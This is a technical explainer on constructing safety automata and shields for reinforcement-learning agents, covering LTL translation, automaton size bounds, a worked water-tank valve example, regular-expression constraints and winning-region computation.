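
A more systematic method treats each subformula that begins with a temporal operator as a variable that is either true or false, and merges two remainders if they agree for every combination of values. This guarantees that the translation terminates, because every remainder combines subformulas of the original rule with "and" and "or". If m of these subformulas begin with a temporal operator, they have 2^m combinations of truth values, so at most 2^(2^m) distinct remainders are left after merging. This bound is doubly exponential in m and exceeds four billion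 for m = 5.

The black boxes hide some contradictions. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(q ∨ XGp) ∧ G(r ∨ XG¬p). After a label with neither q nor r, the remainder contains both Gp and G¬p, which no trace can satisfy together. A program that treats them as unrelated reaches false one step late, after reading any next label. The delay matters a little if the automaton only counts violations or ends episodes. It is harmless for a shield, because every action from the contradictory state leads to the error state, so the contradictory state can't be in the winning region. The black boxes can also hide that two satisfiable remainders mean the same thing. The automaton then has more states than it needs, and a standard minimisation algorithm merges the equivalent ones afterwards.

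### Büchi automata and determinisation

Textbooks usually teach a different method, which works for all of LTL. Könighofer's 2025 lecture slides, *Model Checking for LTL*, present the version that Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper published in 1986. Each state represents a guess about the future as a set that contains, for each subformula of the rule, either the subformula or its negation. A run may pass through the state only if everything in the set turns out to be true.

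The slides work through ¬h U c, "h stays false until c becomes true". Its three subformulas are h, c and the formula itself, and choosing each one or its negation gives 2³ = 8 sets. Each set is a state, and a separate initial state brings the total to nine. Transitions must keep consecutive states consistent. If a state contains Xφ, the next state must contain φ. If a state contains an "until" formula φ U ψ, either it contains ψ, or it contains φ and the next state contains φ U ψ.

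These conditions alone would allow a run whose states all contain ¬h U c even though c never occurs. The acceptance condition rules this out by requiring infinitely many visits to states that contain c or don't contain ¬h U c. A formula with several "until" operators has one such requirement for each, and the algorithm combines them by making one copy of the state space per requirement.

In this simple version, the number of states is always exponential in the size of the formula. Könighofer describes a 1995 algorithm by Rob Gerth, Doron Peled, Vardi and Wolper as more efficient. The algorithm expands the formula step by step and creates only the states it encounters.

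The resulting automaton is nondeterministic, so one state and one label may lead to several next states, one for each guess. Which guess is right can depend on labels that a program monitoring a learning agent hasn't read yet, so the program needs a deterministic automaton. Determinising an arbitrary Büchi automaton requires an elaborate construction, which Shmuel Safra found in 1988. For safety properties, Kupferman and Vardi instead use the much simpler subset construction, which lists every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in. Once the states from which it can't accept any infinite word have been deleted, a bad prefix is complete when the list is empty.

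The bomb rule shows how this works. If one keeps only the least demanding guesses, a nondeterministic automaton for it has three states:

| State | Next state if the label lacks b | Next state if the label contains b |
|---|---|---|
| A: nothing predicted | A | B or C |
| B: off the bombs at the next step | A | none |
| C: off the bombs at the step after next | B | B |

The subset construction starts with the list {A}. After one step on a bomb, the robot must leave within the next two steps, and the list is {B, C}. After a second step on a bomb, B fails and C becomes B, so the list is {B}. After a third, the list is empty. If the robot leaves the bombs after a single step, the list becomes {A, B}. This list permits the same continuations as {A}, because B has the same requirements as A plus one more, so minimisation merges the two. This leaves three safe states, as before.

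Progression and the subset construction are closely related. The list {B, C} corresponds to the remainder φ ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b), with one entry for each side of the "or". Progression keeps both options in a single formula, so it never produces the nondeterministic automaton that the subset construction makes deterministic.

### What translation tools do

Designers rarely carry out either procedure by hand. Spot, a library by Alexandre Duret-Lutz and colleagues, translates LTL formulas into several kinds of automata, including deterministic monitors. A monitor follows a trace for as long as some continuation can satisfy the formula. It has no transition for a label that completes a bad prefix, so sending all missing transitions to an error state produces a safety automaton.

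Spot will also build a monitor for a formula that isn't a safety property, but that monitor enforces only the safety part. For F delivered, the monitor has a single state and never reports a violation. A designer who overlooks this may believe the agent is obeying a rule that nothing enforces, so it makes sense to first run Spot's separate test for whether the formula is a safety property.

Owl, a Java library by Jan Křetínský, Tobias Meggendorfer and Salomon Sickert, translates LTL directly into deterministic automata. Its translations build states from remainders, as progression does, and so avoid Safra's construction.

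Other tools work with finite traces, and many of them rely on MONA, a program from the 1990s that builds and minimises automata for logical formulas. As Cimatti and colleagues recount, Shufang Zhu and co-authors applied it to the safety fragment in 2017. They negated the safety formula to describe its violations, rewrote the result in first-order logic, and used MONA to turn it into an automaton. The rewriting makes the formula longer by only a constant factor. The Python package LTLf2DFA also calls MONA, while Lydia translates the parts of a formula separately and combines the resulting automata.

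*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) translates finite-trace formulas into deterministic automata and uses them to train an agent on recorded data. The formulas include goals the agent must reach as well as hazards it must avoid. The automata are used to compute an additional training loss, which is lower when the trajectories the model generates are more likely to satisfy the formula. This loss encourages compliance but, unlike a shield, doesn't block any action.

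An automaton from a finite-trace translator still has to be converted into a safety automaton, because its accepting states show only whether the formula would hold if the trace ended there. The error states are only those from which no accepting state is reachable. For G(a → X b), the automaton is in a non-accepting state right after a label with a, but the formula can still be satisfied if the next label contains b. If a designer marked every non-accepting state as an error, the agent could never produce a.

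The ordinary "next" operator can make a safety rule fail on finite traces. Suppose an emergency stop must stay pressed once pressed, which the designer writes as G(stop → X stop). This formula works as intended on infinite traces. On a finite trace, however, X stop is false at the last step, so any trace that contains stop must break the rule by the time it ends. The translated automaton therefore goes to the error state at the first press. Replacing the ordinary "next" with the weak "next" fixes the rule. More generally, Cimatti and colleagues prove that, on finite traces, the safety fragment with the weak "next" and without the ordinary one captures exactly the safety properties.

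### How large the automaton can become

Alechina and Logan state that the size of the safety automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi show which part of the translation causes this growth. Besides nondeterministic automata, they use alternating automata, which can split into several copies that must all accept.

| Starting point, of size n | Result | Size of the result |
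|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | alternating Büchi automaton | linear |
| LTL formula | nondeterministic Büchi automaton | exponential at worst |
| nondeterministic Büchi automaton for a safety property | automaton that recognises all bad prefixes | 2^Θ(n) at worst |
| LTL formula for a safety property | automaton that recognises all bad prefixes | at most 2^(2^O(n)), and at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) for some formulas |

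In the last column, O marks an upper bound, Ω a lower bound and Θ both, up to constant factors. The bounds in the last two rows hold even if the automaton for bad prefixes is allowed to be nondeterministic, which Kupferman and Vardi found surprising. Nondeterminism usually makes automata smaller, but here it doesn't help in the worst case.

The proof of the lower bound uses a rule that can be illustrated with an agent that sends k-bit codes. At some point the agent sends a special signal, and the next code must be one it hasn't sent before. An LTL formula whose length grows with k² can express this rule, which is why the lower bound contains a square root. If the agent has already sent all 2^k codes when it gives the signal, the rule is broken immediately because no unused code is left. An automaton can detect this only if it keeps track of which codes have occurred, and 2^k codes have 2^(2^k)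 subsets. With 3-bit codes there are 256 subsets, and with 5-bit codes there are more than four billion.

A nondeterministic automaton becomes much smaller if it doesn't have to recognise every bad prefix. For the code rule, it can wait until the agent sends the next code and check that code against a guessed earlier occurrence. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "tight" if it recognises all bad prefixes, and "fine" if it recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. A fine automaton never misses a violation, but it may report one late.

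Fine automata can be constructed from informative prefixes, which are bad prefixes that contain the full explanation of the violation. For example, the formula G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)) is equivalent to Gp, because q can't be both true and false at the next step. A prefix is therefore bad as soon as it contains a step without p, but it becomes informative only one step later, when q has taken a value and either Xq or X¬q has failed. Checking whether a prefix is informative takes time proportional to the length of the prefix multiplied by the length of the formula.

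Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas by this criterion:

- A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with Gp.
- It is accidentally safe if some bad prefixes are not informative, but every violating trace has one that is.
- It is pathologically safe if some violating trace has no informative prefix at all.

An example of a pathologically safe formula is [G(q ∨ FGp) ∧ G(r ∨ FG¬p)] ∨ Gq ∨ Gr. It is equivalent to Gq ∨ Gr because p can't be true forever from some point on and also false forever from some point on. A finite prefix can't show whether either of these conditions on p holds.

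For intentionally and accidentally safe formulas, an alternating automaton of linear size recognises the informative prefixes, and converting it into a nondeterministic automaton increases its size by a single exponential. The resulting automaton is tight for intentionally safe formulas and fine for accidentally safe ones. Formulas in the safety fragment are never pathologically safe, so designers who use only this fragment always get the smaller automaton. For other formulas, testing for pathological safety is again PSPACE-complete.

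Kupferman and Vardi didn't expect pathologically safe formulas to occur often, and recommended rewriting them. Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, report that formulas the earlier constructions can't handle do occur in practice. They prove that every safety formula, including the pathological ones, has a fine automaton of exponential size, a question the earlier paper had left open. Their construction combines the Büchi automata for the formula and for its negation. With LTL, the second automaton takes little extra work to obtain, because negating a formula adds only one symbol.

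These savings matter most to verification programs, which can work with nondeterministic automata. A shield's safety automaton has to be deterministic, and determinising a fine automaton can bring back the second exponential. This is unavoidable for the code rule, because when the signal comes, the automaton's state must record exactly which codes have occurred, even if the automaton is allowed to report the violation late. A deterministic automaton for this rule therefore needs at least 2^(2^k) states.

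### A rule that needs 1,024 safe states

Even a very short formula can show exponential growth. The formula G(p → Xⁿq), where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X, requires q to hold exactly n steps after each step where p holds. New obligations can arise while older ones are still pending. With n = 3, for example, if p holds at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2, then q must hold at steps 4 and 6 but may be true or false at step 5.

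In general, the automaton must track whether q is due at each of the next n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. All of them can occur, since p may hold at any combination of the last n steps. Each also needs its own state. If two possibilities differ about whether q is due i steps ahead, a sequence in which q holds until that step and then fails violates the rule in one case but not the other. The smallest safety automaton therefore has exactly 2ⁿ safe states. For n = 1 these are the two safe states of G(p → X q), and for n = 10 there are 1,024.

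When n = 10, a nondeterministic automaton that recognizes violations needs only 12 states, while a deterministic one needs 1,025, counting the error state. The nondeterministic automaton guesses which p will go unanswered, counts ten steps and checks that q is missing.

For such rules, shortening the time step from one second to a tenth of a second raises n from 10 to 100 for a ten-second delay, and the number of safe states, 2ⁿ, grows from 1,024 to a number with 31 digits. In an environment where p never occurs twice within fewer than n steps, at most one obligation is pending at any time, and the agent can reach only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ safe states. A program that builds the automaton while it explores the environment, an approach Kupferman and Vardi discuss for verification, creates only the states the agent can reach.

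Many rules that look similar don't grow this way. Counting the states of the smallest automaton by hand gives the following sizes:

| Rule | Safe states |
|---|---|
| Invariant, such as G(¬ghost) | 1 |
| ¬pay W pin | 2 |
| At most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 3 |
| The complete water-tank rule | 7 |
| At most ten consecutive steps on a bomb | 11 |
| Whenever p holds, q holds now or within ten steps | 11 |
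| Whenever p holds, q holds exactly ten steps later | 1,024 |

The water-tank formula is the longest of these, but its automaton is small. The two conditions on the water level need no memory. The valve can't start a new waiting period while an earlier one is running, because changing the setting early violates the formula. Six states record the valve's setting and how long the valve has held it, until it may change again. The seventh is the initial state, before the first label. But if a designer combines several rules that each need their own memory, the number of states can multiply.

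The last two rows of the table differ only in whether q must come within ten steps or exactly ten steps later. In the first case, one occurrence of q satisfies every pending obligation, so the automaton only has to remember the earliest deadline. In the second, each obligation has its own deadline, and the automaton has to remember all of them. If a translated automaton is unexpectedly large, it is worth checking whether the designer meant "exactly".

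## How is a safety automaton built directly?

"Direct construction" can mean drawing up a small automaton that reads labels, the same kind of machine that a translation algorithm produces. It can also mean listing the environment states that the agent must never enter. The size of the automaton depends only on the rule, but the length of the list depends on the environment.

The water tank must never run dry or overflow. If the model of the tank records the level in whole litres, the list of forbidden levels has two entries, 0 and 100. If it records millilitres, the list has 2,000 entries, because every level below 1 litre and every level above 99 litres needs its own. In both cases, the automaton reads the same three labels and has one safe state and one error state.

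In practice, the designer writes a condition such as "level below 1 or above 99", and a program applies it to every state, so nobody has to enter 2,000 numbers by hand. For a rule without memory, this is the same work as defining a label and an invariant. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research on safe exploration defined safety as never visiting an undesirable state, which covers only invariants.

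For the valve rule, the list also has to cover the valve's recent history. With 100 water levels and six relevant valve histories, the designer has to sort 600 states into safe and unsafe. Working out the six histories is already most of the work of building an automaton.

### The valve automaton, step by step

To build an automaton over labels by hand, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Ask what about the past can affect whether a later step breaks the rule.
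2. Make one state for each possible answer, and pick the one that applies before the first step as the initial state.
3. For every state and every letter, write down the next state.
4. Send every letter that breaks the rule to the error state, and let no transition leave it.

For the valve, the designer needs to know the current setting and how many more steps the valve must keep it. This number is two right after a switch, then falls to one and then to zero. Two settings with three possible numbers each make six states. The initial state is a seventh, because the valve has no recorded setting before the first step.

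| State | Next state on *open* | Next state on *close* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open, free | Closed, free |
| Open, free | Open, free | Closed, 2 to go |
| Open, 2 to go | Open, 1 to go | Error |
| Open, 1 to go | Open, free | Error |
| Closed, free | Open, 2 to go | Closed, free |
| Closed, 2 to go | Error | Closed, 1 to go |
| Closed, 1 to go | Error | Closed, free |
| Error | Error | Error |

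The sequence *close, open, close* starts in "Start", passes through "Closed, free" and "Open, 2 to go", and ends in the error state. The permitted sequence *close, open, open, open, close* ends in "Closed, 2 to go".

The limits on the water level add no states. Every letter with the label "level < 1" or "level > 99" leads to the error state, and the table applies unchanged to all other letters. The automaton for the complete tank rule therefore has seven safe states, the same number as the smallest automaton for the LTL formula.

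Like the formula, this automaton ignores a switch at the first step. If the designer knows that the valve has been closed for a while before each run, "Closed, free" can be the initial state. Opening the valve at the first step then starts a waiting period, which took an extra condition in LTL, and the automaton has six safe states instead of seven. Alshiekh and colleagues may have used this smaller version. Combining their automaton with their model of the tank gives 602 states, two of which stand for failures and for departures from the model. The other 600 would fit six automaton states times 100 levels, but 600 isn't divisible by seven.

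### Invariants need one safe state

For an invariant, the first step of the method has only one answer, which gives an automaton with one safe state and an error state. Translating from LTL saves no work here, because the designer must write the condition Φ either way, in the formula G Φ or on the transition to the error state.

An invariant also simplifies learning for the agent. With the valve rule, the agent needs to observe the automaton's state as well as the tank's. The automaton for an invariant stays in the same state until a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent can then learn from the environment state alone if the latest label also determines the state of the abstraction. The abstraction is the coarse model of the environment that a shield uses.

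### Why both routes lead to the same automaton

In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode published a theorem that can be used to find how many states a rule needs. A history is a finite beginning of a trace. Two histories need different states exactly when the rule permits some continuation after one and forbids the same continuation after the other.

After a given history, a deterministic automaton's verdict on a continuation depends only on the state it has reached. If two histories led to the same state but some continuation separated them, the automaton would give the wrong verdict on that continuation after one of them. If no continuation separates two histories, they can share a state. Adding the same letter to both leaves them inseparable, so the shared state has a well-defined next state. One state for each group of inseparable histories is therefore enough, and no deterministic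 automaton can have fewer. All bad prefixes belong to one group, which is the error state, because the rule forbids every continuation after each of them.

For the valve, four short continuations are enough to separate all seven safe states:

| History | State | *open* | *close* | *open, close* | *close, open* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Start | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *open* | Open, free | yes | yes | yes | no |
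| *close* | Closed, free | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *close, open* | Open, 2 to go | yes | no | no | no |
| *close, open, open* | Open, 1 to go | yes | no | yes | no |
| *open, close* | Closed, 2 to go | no | yes | no | no |
| *open, close, close* | Closed, 1 to go | no | yes | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the rule permits the continuation. No two rows are the same, so seven safe states are the minimum.

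The theorem depends only on which traces the rule permits. If a hand-drawn automaton and one translated from a formula describe the same rule, minimising them therefore gives the same result, up to the names of the states. To check a hand-drawn automaton, a program can run it alongside a translated one and visit every pair of states that the two can reach together. For the valve, there are at most 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. If both automata report each violation as early as possible, they disagree on any trace that leads to a pair with exactly one error state. The check won't catch a misreading of the English sentence that went into both.

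Direct construction therefore also can't avoid a large automaton when the rule requires one. For example, the rule that q must hold exactly ten steps after each p needs 1,024 safe states by either route. A designer can get a smaller automaton only by changing the rule or relying on facts about the environment. A designer who knows that p is rare enough can draw just the 11 safe states the agent can reach, but that automaton is wrong for any environment where p occurs more often.

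A designer who builds a safety automaton directly can express every rule that an LTL safety formula can, and some that no LTL formula can. Pierre Wolper's example from the early 1980s is the rule that p must hold at every second step, with no restriction on the steps in between. The automaton needs two safe states and alternates between them. No LTL formula that uses only p can express this rule, but a formula can if the designer adds a proposition that marks every second step.

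### Regular expressions

A designer can also describe the violation and have a program build the automaton. Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, are a convenient notation for the description. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses them to restrict learning agents. A translation function, which serves as the labelling function, turns each step into one of a few symbols, and the regular expression describes the forbidden sequences of symbols.

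Their "no dithering" rule forbids an agent to move left, right, left, right in direct succession, or the reverse. With ℓ for left and r for right, the expression is

.\* ((ℓr)² | (rℓ)²).

.\* stands for any sequence of steps, so the forbidden pattern can occur at any time. The exponent means "twice in a row" and the vertical bar means "or". The paper prints the expression without the outer brackets. By the usual rules of precedence, it would then forbid right, left, right, left only at the beginning of an episode. Leaving out a G in LTL has a similar effect.

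A hand-built automaton for this rule has to record the length of the current run of alternating moves and the last direction. This takes seven safe states, one for each combination of length (one to three) and direction, plus one for no run. An easy mistake is to return to the initial state on every move that doesn't continue the pattern, even though such a move can start a new run. In the sequence ℓ, ℓ, r, ℓ, r, the second ℓ starts a new run, and an automaton that returned to the initial state there would miss the violation three steps later. A program that compiles the expression handles such overlaps automatically.

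However, it can't make the automaton smaller than the minimum size. The pattern ".\*, then p, then any nine steps, then a step without q" is short, but it describes the violations of the rule whose smallest automaton has 1,024 safe states.

Some of Quint and colleagues' rules show the limits of writing expressions by hand. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent can move in eight directions, and the rule forbids returning to the starting point within four moves. They used a Python script to list every sequence that does so, and the resulting expression covers more than a page. For *Breakout*, they instead used a counter that reports a violation after three successive steps on which the paddle is more than 10 pixels to one side of the ball and the agent fails to move back.

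The agent receives the automaton's state as part of its input, along with a cost for each violation. Because violations are rare, the researchers also tried adding a smaller signal on the way to one:

cost = G(qₜ) + β(γΦ(qₜ) − Φ(qₜ₋₁)).

G is the ordinary cost of the automaton state, β sets the weight of the added signal, and γ is the discount factor. The function Φ is larger for automaton states that usually lead to a violation sooner, as estimated from the agent's own runs. The added signal therefore raises the agent's cost when it moves closer to a violation and lowers it when it moves away.

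To enforce a rule strictly, a program checks the agent's chosen action against the automaton and switches to the next-best action if the chosen one would cause a violation. Looking one step ahead is enough only if some permitted action always exists. A rule against dithering meets this condition because the agent can always repeat its last move. One-step lookahead fails for a nearly full tank whose valve has just opened, because leaving the valve open breaks no rule until the tank overflows.

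The experiments used DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games at the time. The table gives violations per 100 steps when the researchers tested the trained agents:

| Rule and game | No constraint | Blocking in training only | Blocking in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering, *Breakout* | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0 |
| No dithering, *Seaquest* | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No dithering, *Space Invaders* | 0.53 | 0.008 | 0 |
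| No four equal moves in a row, *Breakout* | 13.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| No four equal moves in a row, *Seaquest* | 9.74 | 8.30 | 0 |
| No four equal moves in a row, *Space Invaders* | 10.88 | 14.62 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column follow from the method. The middle column is more informative because it shows what the agents did once the block was removed. They had largely stopped dithering, but in *Space Invaders* they made the same move four times in a row more often than agents that had never faced the rule. Agents that obey a rule while violations are blocked therefore haven't necessarily learned it.

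A correct automaton can still enforce a poorly chosen rule. With the *Breakout* counter, the mean score fell from 272 to 218 when blocking was used throughout, and the researchers concluded that their limit of 10 pixels was too strict.

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the rule was not to touch a hazard. This is an invariant, so an automaton needs only one safe state to express it. Quint and colleagues instead gave the agent an automaton whose states divide the distance to the nearest hazard into ten levels. Minimisation would merge these states because they make no difference to the rule, but they can help the agent learn. Compared with the same algorithm without this information, the agent earned more reward at a lower total cost over training in 6 of 12 environments. When safety was measured by violations at the end of training instead, the agent did better on both reward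 and safety in only four.

### Monitors written in code

Designers can also write automata as ordinary program code, for example with MASA-Safe-RL, an open-source Python library by Goodall and colleagues that is still at an early stage of development. According to its documentation page *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, the library requires a finished automaton, either from another tool or built by hand. Its LTL module has no temporal operators. Designers use "and", "or" and "not" to write a condition, called a guard, for each transition, and the automaton's states keep track of earlier events.

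Guards keep the work manageable. With ten propositions there are 1,024 possible labels, and a full transition table would need an entry for each of them in every state. A guard such as "bomb" covers half of them at once. In the tutorial MASA's *LTL Safety Colour Bomb*, the rule "never enter a bomb cell" takes two lines:

```
dfa = DFA([0, 1], 0, [1])
dfa.add_edge(0, 1, Atom("bomb"))
```

The first line creates the states 0 and 1, makes 0 the initial state and marks 1 as the violation. The second line adds the only transition between them.

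Another automaton in the tutorial allows the agent to enter a bomb cell but requires it to stay there for one more step before leaving. An agent that moves right four times onto a bomb breaks this rule if it leaves immediately, but complies if it waits one step first. Both runs violate the "never" rule from the fourth move on. To switch between the rules, the designer changes only the automaton, not the grid or the labels.

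In a larger example, an agent that has touched a bomb must reach a medic in time and remain there. The automaton counts the steps of the recovery period, so its violation state is number 21. A designer can write a loop to create the states for such a countdown instead of typing in each one.

A designer who codes an automaton directly can't forget the G operator, because the monitor reads every step of the run. Mistakes are more likely in the transitions, which the program handles according to conventions that a drawing of the automaton doesn't show. Three of the conventions in the MASA source code matter for a rule like the tank's.

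If several guards are true at once, the program takes the transition that the designer added first. For example, the state "Open, free" might have a transition to itself with the guard *open*, followed by a transition to the error state with the guard *level > 99*. When the tank overflows with the valve open, both guards are true, so the monitor stays in the safe state. The documentation therefore advises designers to make guards mutually exclusive.

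Adding a second transition between the same two states replaces the first. A designer who adds one transition to the error state for *level < 1* and then another for *level > 99* ends up with only the second, so the monitor no longer reports a dry tank. The two conditions have to go into a single guard, joined by "or".

If no guard is true, the automaton stays in its current state. This is why the two-line example works, and it makes the error state permanent without extra code. But if a designer forgets the transition from "Open, 2 to go" to the error state on *close*, the monitor doesn't detect that the valve was closed too early. In the bomb rule with its limit of two consecutive steps, forgetting the transitions back to zero makes the monitor count all steps on bombs instead of consecutive ones, so it raises a false alarm at the third.

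In Spot's monitors, by contrast, a missing transition means a violation. Spot's manual page *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* gives a monitor for the rule that yellow must never directly follow red. Its two states record whether the last label contained red, and the "red" state has no transition for labels that contain yellow. If a designer copies these transitions into MASA without adding the error state, the monitor stays in the "red" state when yellow appears and never reports a violation.

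## How does the automaton give the set of unsafe states?

The automaton enters its error state only once a violation has occurred, so the set of unsafe states also has to include every state from which the environment can force a violation. Finding these states requires a model of the environment and a search through everything that can happen in it. The search uses no part of the automaton except its states and transitions, so it works the same way whether the designer drew the automaton by hand or translated it from a formula.

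### A coarse model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues call the model an abstraction. It is also a safety automaton, but it describes the environment instead of the rule. It reads labels and actions, and it must stay in its safe states on every trace that the real MDP can produce. It enters its error state when the environment does something the model rules out.

The abstraction may also accept traces that never occur in reality. It contains no rewards or probabilities and records only whether a response to an action is possible. A designer can therefore write a finite abstraction of an MDP that has infinitely many states or is not known exactly.

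For the water tank, the abstraction needs only the range of possible level changes, which follows from the tank's flow rates. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second with it closed. If the level is 50 and the valve is open, the abstraction accepts 50, 51 or 52 as the next level, while 53 sends it to its error state. The three labels of the tank rule don't distinguish 50 litres from 53, so the labels must also include the level in whole litres, though the rule's automaton doesn't need this extra detail.

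A looser abstraction is more likely to be correct, but it makes the shield more restrictive. An abstraction that let any level follow any other would be correct for every tank. It would also let the tank run dry at any moment, so no action would count as safe.

### A game against the environment

The next step is to form the product of the automaton and the abstraction, which stands in for the environment. Both move on the same label and action. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the product as a safety game. In each round the environment picks a label and the agent picks an action, and the agent wins if the game never leaves the safe states. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every response that the abstraction allows, however unlikely, even though most environments don't work against the agent.

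Alechina and Logan compute the winning region, the states from which the agent can always win this game, with a loop:

1. Start with all safe states of the product.
2. Remove every state in which the agent has no safe action, meaning an action that leads to a remaining state whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly the safe actions.

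The example game has three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions, *stay* and *go*. Only state 2 is unsafe. In state 0, *stay* keeps the game in 0 and *go* can take it to 1. In state 1, the environment can move the game to 2 after either action.

| Pass | States before the pass | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | Both actions can lead to 2. |
| 2 | 0 | none | *Stay* keeps the game in 0. |

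The winning region is {0}, and the only permitted action there is *stay*. Going to state 1 is not itself a violation, but from there the agent can't guarantee that it will avoid one. Alechina and Logan write that a shield excludes an action only if it "must" lead to an unsafe state. Their algorithm is stricter, since it also excludes actions such as *go*, after which a violation is possible but not certain.

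Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so the loop always ends. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a faster version that works backwards from the unsafe states and takes time proportional to the size of the game.

The set of unsafe states also depends on whether the agent sees the environment's label before it acts. It does in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, but in Alechina and Logan's game the agent must act first. An agent that can win when it acts first can also win when it sees the label first, but the reverse doesn't always hold. If a designer solves the game assuming the agent sees the label first, but the sensor delivers each label one step late, the permitted actions may be unsafe.

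### The limits for the water tank

Most states in the 602-state tank game of Alshiekh and colleagues are winning. The few losing states are easy to find by hand, using the six valve states of the hand-built automaton and the levels from 1 to 99 litres.

In "Open, 1 to go", the agent has to leave the valve open for another second, which can add 2 litres. At 98 or 99 litres the tank may overflow, so the first pass removes these two states, along with "Open, 2 to go" at the same levels. The second pass removes "Open, 2 to go" at 96 and 97 litres, because the level can reach 98 or 99 with one second still to go. On the dry side, the first pass removes both "Closed, 1 to go" and "Closed, 2 to go" at 1 litre, and the second removes "Closed, 2 to go" at 2 litres. The third pass removes nothing. Nine of the 594 combinations are losing, and the rest form the winning region:

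| Valve state | Levels in the winning region | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 2 to go | 1 to 95 | *open* |
| Open, 1 to go | 1 to 97 | *open* |
| Open, free | 1 to 99 | *open* up to 97, *close* from 4 |
| Closed, 2 to go | 3 to 99 | *close* |
| Closed, 1 to go | 2 to 99 | *close* |
| Closed, free | 1 to 99 | *close* from 2, *open* up to 93 |

The paper gives the same two limits for changing the valve, 93 and 4, and they also follow from the flow rates. Opening the valve commits the agent to three steps that can each raise the level by up to 2 litres. The level x must therefore satisfy x + 6 ≤ 99, so it can be at most 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three steps that can each lower the level by up to 1 litre, so x − 3 ≥ 1 and the level must be at least 4. Alechina and Logan state the rates slightly differently, with a rise of 1 to 2 litres while the valve is open, but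 the limits are the same because they depend only on the largest possible rise and fall.

An error in the assumed rates shifts the limits. If the designer assumes that up to 3 litres can flow in per second when the true maximum is 2, the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93, which blocks a few safe actions. If the designer assumes 2 when the true maximum is 3, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the level can reach 102.

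Sometimes the loop removes every state. Suppose the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening it could then add 100 litres, too much at any level, but leaving it closed could eventually drain the tank. No shield exists for this rule. As a practical solution, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes lowering the safety requirements where possible.

### Behaviour outside the model

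The game also needs a convention for an environment that leaves the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent. With Q and F for all states and the safe states of the rule's automaton, and M and F_M for those of the abstraction, the safe states of the game are

(F × M) ∪ (Q × (M \ F_M)).

A product state is safe if the rule's automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction is in its error state. The authors merge all product states where the abstraction is in its error state into a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins.

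If leaving the abstraction counted as a loss for the agent, the environment player could win every game by making an impossible move, and no shield would exist. Alechina and Logan still call the choice to count it as a win debatable. A shield permits every action that keeps the game in the winning region. Once the game reaches the paradise state, it never leaves that region, so the shield permits every action. If the inflow unexpectedly rises and the level jumps from 50 to 53 litres in one second, the shield will from then on let the agent open the valve at 99 litres or switch it every second. A single faulty sensor reading could have the same effect.

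The shield therefore guarantees that the agent won't break the rule unless the environment has left the abstraction, at that step or earlier. A program that runs the shield already tracks the abstraction, so it can raise an alarm when this happens and switch to a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

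In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the specification instead. They write it in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run in the step after high water and be off in the step after methane appears. The designer assumes high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both guarantees.

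Their program detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions to fit what it has observed. If no shield exists for the new specification, it weakens the guarantees too. In experiments with the pump and with *Seaquest*, the agents complied fully with the rules and earned nearly the best possible reward. After a repair, however, those rules may be weaker than the original ones. The designer of a real mine pump would probably want to decide in advance whether it should risk a flood or an explosion.

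### Restricting or correcting the agent's choice

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) had already described a component that attaches to any finished system and corrects it. Both kinds of shield use the same winning region.

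A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of common algorithms such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO) do. The agent then makes the final choice among the safe actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a fully trained agent that has no information about the shield.

A post-shield needs a rule for replacing the actions it blocks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists a fixed safe action, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the agent rates highest. A fixed action doesn't work for the tank because, when the valve is free to change, *open* is the only safe action at 1 litre and *close* is the only safe action at 99 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

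The designer also has to decide how the agent learns from a correction. Suppose the agent tries to close the valve too early and the shield keeps it open. The training program can penalise the attempt, which teaches the agent to avoid it without a real violation. It can instead give the attempt the reward for keeping the valve open, but the agent may then learn to rely on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training in both cases, because neither method guarantees a safe final policy.

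### Why the agent should see the automaton's state

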